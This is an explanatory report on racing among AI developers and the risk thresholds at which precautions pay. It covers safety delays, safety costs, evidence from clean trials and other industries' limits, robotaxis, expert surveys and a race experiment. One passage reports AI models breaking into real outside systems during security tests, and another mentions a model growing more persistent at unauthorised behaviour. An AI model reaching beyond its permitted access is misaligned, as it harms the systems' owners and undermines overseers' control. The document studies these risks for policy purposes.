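The figures can also be too low, because they measure how long companies under competitive pressure chose to wait, and proper precautions may take longer. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. His own company adopted a wait of 14 days. With one such model a year, 60 to 90 days would imply a speed factor of 1.16 to 1.25 if all research stopped during the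 wait. The factor would be lower in practice, because researchers could go on using older models.

Some safety delays are open-ended. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reports that OpenAI postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) twice in the summer of 2025 and couldn't say how long the extra safety tests would take. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused the training of its most advanced models. Training was to resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. These announcements show that precautions take time, but a regulator can't put the length of a delay into a formula until the delay is over.

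Outsiders can't easily check the dates either. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. The company's stock-market prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because a false statement there carries legal risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. This appears to be the delay that Amodei later put at six weeks, so the two accounts should count as one case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. They could confirm such dates if their terms allow it.

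The speed factor, s, has to compare the same developer with and without its precautions, so it should exclude speed gained in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate does not justify setting s at 2, because METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself, which a careful developer can use too. Talented staff and more computing power can also make one company faster than another without any skipped precautions.

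Faster development can still raise the speed factor indirectly, by making safety checks a larger share of the schedule. If AI cuts the rest of the work from twelve months to six but a safety check still takes six weeks, the factor rises from 1.12 to 1.23 and the collective threshold from 0.10 to 0.19. Neither rises if AI speeds up the safety work as much as the rest.

Vaccine trials make a useful comparison because their dates are public. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, on 16 March, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it on 18 December, 340 days after the design. Skipping the trials would have saved far less than the nine months they took, because Moderna built much of its manufacturing capacity during them and couldn't have sold millions of doses in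 March. The speed factor from skipping them would therefore have been well below 340/63, or 5.4.

A single precaution is easier to assess. The agency asked for safety data covering a median of at least two months after the last dose. Dropping that requirement would have saved at most two months out of eleven, a speed factor of no more than 1.22. The real gain would have been smaller, because Moderna also needed time for enough volunteers to become infected to show whether the vaccine worked.

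### The cost of precautions

In a long race without detection, the collective threshold for two developers is 2c/b. Each careful developer receives half of b, so the threshold equals the share of its income that it spends on precautions. With more developers, the threshold still equals this share. In the earlier two-developer examples, with b = 4 and c = 1, the share is one half.

The share at Anthropic appears much smaller, though the figures are incomplete. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that during the pretraining delay the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and related projects. That is about 2% of the staff, based on the headcount of about 5,300 that thezvi takes from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

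This 2% adds to the people who already worked on safety, so the total must be higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That fraction could be a tenth or a third.

Staff numbers are also a poor guide to spending. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so it spent about $17 billion. More than half of this, $8.95 billion, went on computing and infrastructure. A small safety team that runs large experiments may therefore cost more than a big one that doesn't. Because spending and revenue were nearly equal, safety's share of spending is close to its share of revenue.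 At 2%, safety would have cost about $340 million in those six months, and at 20% about $3.4 billion.

Some precautions make a model less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

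Moonshot wanted the score to fall, so the 9.5-point drop measures how well the precaution worked rather than what it cost. The cost is what customers would have paid for the missing skill, plus any damage to the model's other abilities. Moonshot says it kept the general coding skills. If so, the cost may be close to zero for most customers, though probably not for security firms that use hacking skills to test their own defences. A score of 81% also leaves much of the danger in place, so the remaining risk needs its own estimate.

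Safety work that improves the product causes a similar problem. The pretraining delay was partly for better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company with no interest in public safety would also want to protect its most valuable property. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and needed a better balance between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. Many paying customers would want that fixed too. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice for which it was known, which would be another benefit to subtract. (He has an obvious interest in saying so.)

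The safety cost should include only what a developer would save by ignoring the risk of disaster, minus anything the precautions bring in. Company accounts are unlikely to list this amount separately. An auditor could ask which safety projects the company would keep if it knew that no disaster could happen.

The US government committed up to about $955 million to develop Moderna's vaccine, including its final trial with about 30,000 volunteers. That is about 5% of the $17.7 billion that Moderna earned from the vaccine in 2021. Moderna's own safety cost was lower because taxpayers covered much of it.

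### What a latecomer can earn

The size of the prize helps show whether a race is short or long. Anthropic's stock-market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is about 37 times the $35 billion of revenue that thezvi reports for the twelve months to September. Investors evidently expect most of the money to come later, which fits a short race better than a long one. But the valuation could reflect either a final prize or many more years of ordinary sales, and only a final prize would make the race short.

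The short-race formulas also assume that the loser gets nothing. Anthropic's history is evidence against this. In the summer of 2022 it had finished its first Claude chatbot but chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* puts the likely cost of the delay at billions of dollars, but four years on, Anthropic was earning more than $16 billion in half a year.

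The lead also seems to bring in revenue mainly while it lasts. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow by the company's standards and attributes partly to rivals having better models at the time. If customers switch that readily, the prize for each new model is temporary. Early customers still seem valuable, since the prospectus also shows that those who had spent $100 twelve months earlier were now spending about $900. But the whole market was growing fast, so much of that increase might have gone to any good supplier.

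Open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up, and the answer depends on the test:

- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.
- The analysis of 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.
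- For open models that set a new record, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds gaps from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

Private tests may give the better estimate, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Amodei gives similar leads, with US companies rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A leader with a four-month lead could therefore spend six weeks on precautions and stay ahead. Waiting four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would use up the whole lead. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches, estimates that Anthropic's decision to wait probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

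Interconnects argues that customers go on paying for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible, even as open models improve and take over older tasks at much lower prices. A follower may therefore match what the leader could do four months earlier and still earn very little from it.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, let alone that it would be profitable. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

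In Covid vaccines, the loser's share depended heavily on how late it was. The US authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine one week before Moderna's. For 2021, Pfizer reported about $36.8 billion in sales of its vaccine and Moderna $17.7 billion, so Moderna got roughly a third of the total. The gap probably had more to do with how many doses each could make than with the one-week delay. Novavax, whose vaccine the US authorised only in July 2022, had total revenue of about $2 billion that year.

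To see how much this matters, let a careful developer that finishes behind a fast rival receive a share λ of the prize, even if the rival has a disaster. The rival gets the rest if it avoids disaster. For two developers in a short race, the risk-dominance condition becomes

1/2 + λ > (1 − p) × [(1 − λ)s + s/2]

which gives a selection threshold of

**p > 1 − (1 + 2λ)/((3 − 2λ)s)**

At λ = 0, this is the published formula. With s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 when the latecomer gets nothing (λ = 0) to 0.52 when it gets a third of the prize and 0.33 when it gets half. With an equal split, the threshold equals the collective threshold and the dilemma zone disappears. A regulator could therefore learn more about competitive pressure from latecomers' sales than from a more precise estimate of testing time.

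Per-round averaging treats an early prize as worth s times as much, which also needs checking. Arriving six weeks earlier mostly brings the same income forward, so at a discount rate of 10% a year it adds only about 1% to a product's value over its life. Speed can seem much more valuable during rapid growth, because when revenue grows by 45% a quarter, a company six weeks ahead has about 19% more revenue on any given date.

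### A range of thresholds

The next table combines these estimates. The selection thresholds use per-round averages, and all the figures assume equal rivals, no detection and a disaster that ruins only the developer who causes it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from precautions (reported) | 6 weeks | 4 months | 6 months |
| Rest of development (assumed) | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
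| Speed factor (calculated) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Safety's share of income (assumed) | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Short race** | | | |
| Collective, averaged per round | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Collective, one-off prize discounted at 10% a year | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Selection, 2 developers, loser gets nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Selection, 2 developers, loser gets a third | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
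| Selection, 4 developers, loser gets nothing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| **Long race, 2 developers** | | | |
| Collective | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Selection, always careful | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The delays and the count of four developers come from published reports. The 2% figure has some basis in Anthropic's staff transfer, but 10% and 20% are guesses at what a "substantial fraction" might mean. The figure of one third for the loser comes from vaccines, where both companies had completed their trials. The discount rate is conventional.

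When four developers compete and the losers get nothing, the selection threshold is between 0.89 and 0.94 whichever delay is right, so better data on testing times would hardly change the conclusion that competition favours speed. The collective threshold is far less certain. For a six-month delay, it is 0.50 if developers can start another equally valuable race as soon as they finish one, but 0.05 if the prize comes only once. A regulator should find out which case applies to the industry before commissioning a survey of testing times.

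## Placing the risk above or below a threshold when data are scarce

A policymaker who has computed a threshold only needs to know whether a technology's risk is above or below it. With a collective threshold of 33%, an expert who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 12% would give the same advice, although their estimates differ by a factor of six.

It also helps to start with the threshold that the decision depends on. For a regulator considering a rule in a short race, that is the collective threshold, or the social threshold if a disaster would harm outsiders. It is less urgent to know whether competing developers would have taken precautions anyway, since a redundant rule does little damage.

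### Counting clean trials

The simplest evidence is a series of trials in which nothing went wrong. If the trials are independent and each has a risk p of going wrong, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So after n clean trials, the risk is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*.

The next table applies the exact formula to thresholds from the earlier examples, and to a risk of 1 in 10,000.

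| Risk to rule out | Where it comes from | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Selection threshold, short race, two developers | 2 |
| 0.33 | Collective threshold, same race | 8 |
| 0.174 | Lone developer without liability | 16 |
| 0.039 | Lone developer with liability of 400 | 76 |
| 0.002 | Social threshold with outside harm of 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | A typical limit for risks to the public | About 30,000 |

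Two clean trials are enough to conclude that competition won't favor precautions in that race, but showing that the technology is safe enough for the people around it takes hundreds of times as many trials.

A disaster during testing raises the number of trials needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one disaster, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Ruling out a risk of 1/3 takes 13 trials if there has been one disaster, instead of 8 if there have been none.

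Showing that a risk is above a low threshold can take much less evidence. If the risk were 0.002, there would be less than a 5% chance of any disaster in the first 25 trials. A single disaster in those trials is therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is above 0.002.

A regulator who only wants to choose the option with the better expected outcome can stop testing well before reaching 95% confidence. If the regulator starts by treating every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average estimate of the risk after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). Two clean trials bring it down to 25%, which is below the collective threshold, and about 500 bring it below 0.002. The starting assumption is arbitrary, though, and strongly affects the estimate when n is small.

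The harder problem is finding enough trials. Each trial of p is a whole project run without precautions, and few technologies have had eight of those. A clean record of careful projects limits how high the residual risk, q, is likely to be, but it provides almost no evidence about p.

Dividing a project into smaller trials doesn't reduce the evidence needed. If people will use a product a million times and the total risk of an accident over those uses, p, is 1/3, the risk per use is about 0.4 in a million. Ruling out a risk that size takes 7.4 million uses without an accident, more than seven times as many as the product will ever have.

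The trials also have to be alike and independent. Eight AI models built by the same method might share a flaw that appears only in a situation that has not yet arisen, and they would then count as little more than one trial.

### The limits that other industries use

Aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety all have numerical limits for serious accidents.

In US aviation, a catastrophic failure has to be "extremely improbable". Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), this means nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. Engineers translate the phrase into an average probability per flight hour, with a conventional limit of one in a billion. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers the calculation.

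The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the reasoning behind that number. Faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, so the objective became fewer than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing one accident per 10 million hours by 100 gives each failure a limit of one per billion hours.

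Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. The commission also uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year.

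| Limit | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Reactor core damage, 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Industrial accident killing 50 or more, 1 in 5,000 per year | 15,000 plant-years |
| Death of a worker, 1 in 1,000 per year | 3,000 worker-years |

These limits are set per hour or per year, and some limit the risk to one person rather than the probability of the accident, so a regulator has to convert them before comparing them with p. A plant that runs for 40 years at the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year has a 0.8% chance of such an accident over its life, far below the 17.4% at which a lone developer without liability starts to want precautions.

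Manufacturers can't fly a new aircraft for 3 billion hours before selling it, so engineers test the parts and calculate the risk of the whole. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 flight hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that each system meets the 1-in-32,000 rate takes fewer than 100,000 hours of testing without a failure. The method works only if engineers know how a system can fail and the parts are independent. If one power cut can disable both systems, multiplying their failure rates does not give the risk of losing both.

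### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis repeat much the same task millions of times, so they build up a record that most new technologies lack. The obvious threshold is the crash rate of human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared its crashes over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human drivers' 3.77. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the upper limit on the expected number of crashes, after observing three, is 7.8.

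An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the main result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers had, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had slightly more crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

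The comparison has limits. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. The cars are safer than that average on the streets where they operate, but they might not have the same advantage over a sober, attentive driver.

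Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its death rate differs from that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles such tests take. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 275 million without a death. The test for deaths takes about 70 times as many miles because deaths are about 70 times rarer.

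Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that is the required distance only if nobody has died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The benchmark also changes over time. The national rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 (Truck News, *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At 1.02, the requirement is 294 million miles without a death. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

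It takes much less evidence to tell which side of a threshold a risk is on when the true risk is far from it. Suppose a fleet's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 500 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. If it were 80% lower, about 580 million miles would give the fleet an 87% chance of passing the test.

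Comparing rates in different units can put a risk on the wrong side of a threshold. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers.

Simulation can provide evidence while road testing builds up. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can cover events that a fleet rarely encounters, but their reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

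### Incidents without a count of tests

Other robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't easily calculate their crash rates. Reports of AI incidents also leave out how much the systems were used.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

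Four incidents in 100 tests would be a rate of 4%, while four in 100,000 would be 0.004%. It is also unclear which tests to count. A model without an internet connection can't break into anything outside, so properly sealed tests are no evidence of restraint. If only ten tests had a connection, four incidents would be a rate of 40%.

To estimate the risk of disaster, a regulator also has to multiply the rate of break-ins by the share of them that end in disaster. If none of four break-ins did, the exact version of the rule of three only puts that share below 53%, with 95% confidence.

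Incident reports are useful even without a count of tests, because they prove that a type of incident can happen and show how. To estimate its probability, a regulator should require companies to report how many tests they ran, under what conditions, and how they looked for incidents. Otherwise, a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't.

### Asking experts

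Nobody can run repeated trials of a disaster that would kill a million people, so regulators must rely partly on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

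For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, within five years. These are the panel's average probabilities for four of the 24 risks:

| Risk | No new precautions | 95% interval for the average | With cost-effective precautions |
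|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%, and all 24 still averaged at least 5% with precautions.

The intervals measure uncertainty about the panel's average, not disagreement among its members. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. If four fifths of a panel say 1% and the rest say 90%, the average is about 19%, which no member believes. That average would still be the right estimate for a regulator who trusted all the members equally and cared only about average payoffs.

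The averages may well be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who are worried about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of disaster, in which about 800 million people die.

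Other numbers in the literature involve even more judgement. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% risk in their model on several surveys, none of which reported that number. Median forecasts of human extinction were around 5%. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. An earlier survey put the total risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Their 15% is a reasonable compromise, and the exact figure hardly matters in the earlier example with thresholds of 4% and 27%, because risks of 5%, 15% and 21.5% all lie between them and lead to the same conclusion.

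Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, around 100 times the British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. The comparison supports their argument, but their definition of catastrophe also covers a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths, which the British limit wasn't written for.

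A regulator can't put the panel's numbers directly into the race formulas. The experts estimated the chance that a whole category of AI risk leads to catastrophe somewhere in the world, while the formulas use the risk from one developer. If five developers contributed equally and independently to a total risk of 21.5%, each would account for 4.7%. If the experts had overestimated the danger tenfold, each developer's risk would fall to about 0.5%.

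The possible values for one developer then run from about 0.5% to 21.5%, where the top of the range assumes that a single developer creates all the danger. This range is above a threshold of 0.2% and below one of 33%, but the survey isn't precise enough to place the risk above or below a threshold of 5% or 10%.

### Choosing when the range includes the threshold

When the risk could plausibly be above or below a threshold, a regulator needs a rule for choosing without a reliable probability. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is one such rule. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The regulator works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option with the smallest.

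This is easy to calculate when payoffs are linear in p, as they are in the race model. The regret from a wrong choice is then proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold. Regret from requiring precautions is greatest when the risk is at the low end of the range, and regret from allowing fast development is greatest when it is at the high end. The regulator should therefore require precautions if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

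Suppose the risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. The midpoint is 0.35, just above the collective threshold of 0.33 for a short race with a speed factor of 1.5. In the earlier example with 100 rounds, each developer's earnings per round were:

| | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 51.0 | 51.0 | 18.3 |
| Both fast | 69.3 | 30.8 | 20.2 |

Precaution is only narrowly better. If enforcing the rule cost each developer 1 per round, precaution's largest regret would be 19.3, compared with 19.2 for allowing fast development, which would then be the better choice. A mistaken rule could also leave a few big firms in control of the market because, as Han notes, heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large companies.

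Harm to outsiders changes the result much more than this. If a disaster also does outsiders harm equivalent to 50 per round for each developer, the threshold falls to about 0.20. The largest regret is then 13.3 for requiring precautions and 50.2 for allowing fast development.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that the answer depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which are usually the least reliable numbers. If someone persuades the regulator that the risk could be as low as 0.01, the midpoint drops to 0.305 and the rule favours speed, even though the more likely values have not changed. A company and a campaign group could each get the answer they want by extending one end of the range.

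The midpoint can also mislead when the range covers several orders of magnitude. If the risk is between 0.0001 and 0.01, the midpoint is about 0.005 and is determined almost entirely by the upper end. That is above a threshold of 0.002, so precaution appears justified even if most experts think the risk is closer to 0.001. Many people would accept that bias for an irreversible disaster, but the regulator should be aware of it.

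Under maximin, a more cautious rule, the developer chooses the option with the best worst case. In the example, careful development never earns less than 51 while fast development may earn only 30.8, so maximin favours precaution. It would still do so if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.35, where precautions could lower developers' earnings by as much as 25 per round and raise them by at most 1. Minimax regret is more useful because it also counts the loss from being too careful.

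### Deciding now or waiting for evidence

A regulator can also postpone the decision, but by the time a technology's effects are clear, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma discussed earlier. Waiting for clean trials creates the same problem, since a technology with 1,500 of them is already an established industry. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that can be corrected later.

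Economists have calculated the value of keeping that possibility open. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and would bring society a benefit of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. Introducing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. If a year of research would settle whether it is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 90, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average, because society would introduce the technology only if it was harmless.

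The option of waiting lowers the threshold for holding back. If the choice is now or never, society should hold back when the chance of danger is above 25%, but if it can wait a year and find out whether the technology is dangerous, it should hold back when that chance is above about 3%.

This depends on the harm being irreversible. If society could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 30, introducing it immediately would be worth 74, slightly more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed more generally in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that even someone who cares only about average outcomes should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step when better information is on its way. Their example was building on unspoilt land.

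Gollier, Jullien and Treich found in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000) that the argument doesn't always hold when harm builds up gradually. Better information in the future is a reason to keep options open, but it also makes the future easier to manage, which is a reason to worry less today. Which reason matters more depends on people's attitude to risk. The prospect of learning more calls for extra caution now under the square-root utility used earlier for a lone developer, but it can call for less caution if people dislike risk more strongly.

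In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a technology that many sectors could use but that might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and a disaster is hard to undo in sectors that have already switched. It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. They also found that faster productivity growth can justify slower adoption if it makes a disaster proportionally more damaging. Companies that don't pay for all the harm adopt the technology too quickly.

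But waiting can also cause considerable harm, as driverless cars show. To explain why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect, Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its own figures also support it. Human drivers would have had about 841 more crashes with injuries than Waymo's cars over the same 271 million miles.

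Waiting may also produce no new knowledge. If the year of research in the example above fails, society will have to decide knowing no more than before, and with a smaller benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the research has at least a 13% chance of settling the question. A well-designed study should easily have that chance, but a pause in which nobody does any research won't.

For some technologies, most of the evidence comes from use. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before people started using them. They recommended pilot projects and adaptive regulation. Under adaptive regulation, the regulator collects data from limited use, reviews them on a fixed schedule and changes the safety requirements based on the results. The regulator then doesn't have to choose between a ban and full approval while evidence is scarce.

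A pilot project works for cars because a crash harms few people and the company can withdraw the fleet the same day. With an engineered virus or an AI system that could escape control, the first failure might do damage far beyond the pilot. The evidence then has to come from sealed laboratories, tests of separate parts and close study of near misses, and a delay is worthwhile only if somebody is funding that work.

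## Checking whether people and companies behave as the thresholds predict

Even if a regulator estimates that a technology's risk is above the selection threshold, developers may not take precautions, because that prediction depends on them noticing which choices bring higher payoffs and making those choices more often. Fernández Domingos and Han tested a prediction of this kind on people, using the two-player race whose payoff table appears in the first section.

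### A race between volunteers

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 of them, in 172 pairs, made from the second round onwards. Most of the others ran out of time on a screen or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played one race as a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between a careful step of length 1 and a fast step of length 1.5, then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 units each.

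As in the race model, a player's risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds they had played fast, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only the winner could suffer one, or both players if they tied.

A race lasted nine rounds on average. For players who are always careful or always fast, the average total earnings are:

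| | Rival always careful | Rival always fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always fast** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

As calculated earlier, this gives a collective threshold of 0.13, a best-reply threshold of 0.51 and a selection threshold of 0.66. A player who is certain that its rival will go fast does better by being careful only if the risk is above 0.92, because a careful player who loses earns so little.

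These figures assume that if a player has a setback after a tie, it loses its income from the rounds as well as its half of the prize. The participants' instructions and the paper's payoff formulas support this, but one sentence in the appendix could mean that only the half-prize is at risk. If so, the collective threshold would be 0.18 and the selection threshold 0.73, and all three groups would still be on the same side of each. The instructions also mistakenly gave the average length as ten rounds, but that moves the thresholds by only about one percentage point.

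### No switch between 60% and 90%

Fernández Domingos and Han began with the 60% and 90% groups, which lie on opposite sides of the selection threshold. Before collecting data, they registered the hypothesis that people would be more careful at 90%.

| Maximum risk | Position | What competition should select | Fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below all the thresholds | Fast | 64% |
| 60% | Between best-reply and selection thresholds | Fast | 56% |
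| 90% | Above the selection threshold | Careful | 56% |

Players in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. If the threshold described their behavior, nearly all would have gone fast at 60% and nearly all would have been careful at 90%. The samples were large enough to rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more in the share who went fast.

The mistake was expensive by the game's standards. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always careful would have earned £1.18 each, compared with an average of £0.14 each if both were always fast. A player who went fast in 56% of rounds and then won had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

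There is some sign that people respond to risk over a wider range. The 10% group chose the fast option 8 percentage points more often than the 60% group, a difference that is only just statistically significant. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the group averages are clear. The significance test also treats the two members of a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. In the regressions that allow for this, the differences between the risk groups are not significant.

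Fernández Domingos and Han also added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants weren't behaving as the original model predicted. They began running it in November 2024, after the other two groups had finished. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Nationality didn't predict fast choices, so the difference probably matters little, but the comparison is weaker than one between groups recruited together.

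Participants' attitudes to risk had no detectable effect either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to go fast. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a lone developer who dislikes risk should take precautions sooner, because a careful player in a race risks losing the prize to a rival. Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably fear either that or the setback that going fast might cause. Fernández Domingos and Han note that attitudes to risk are also weak predictors in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

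### What the null result does to the selection threshold

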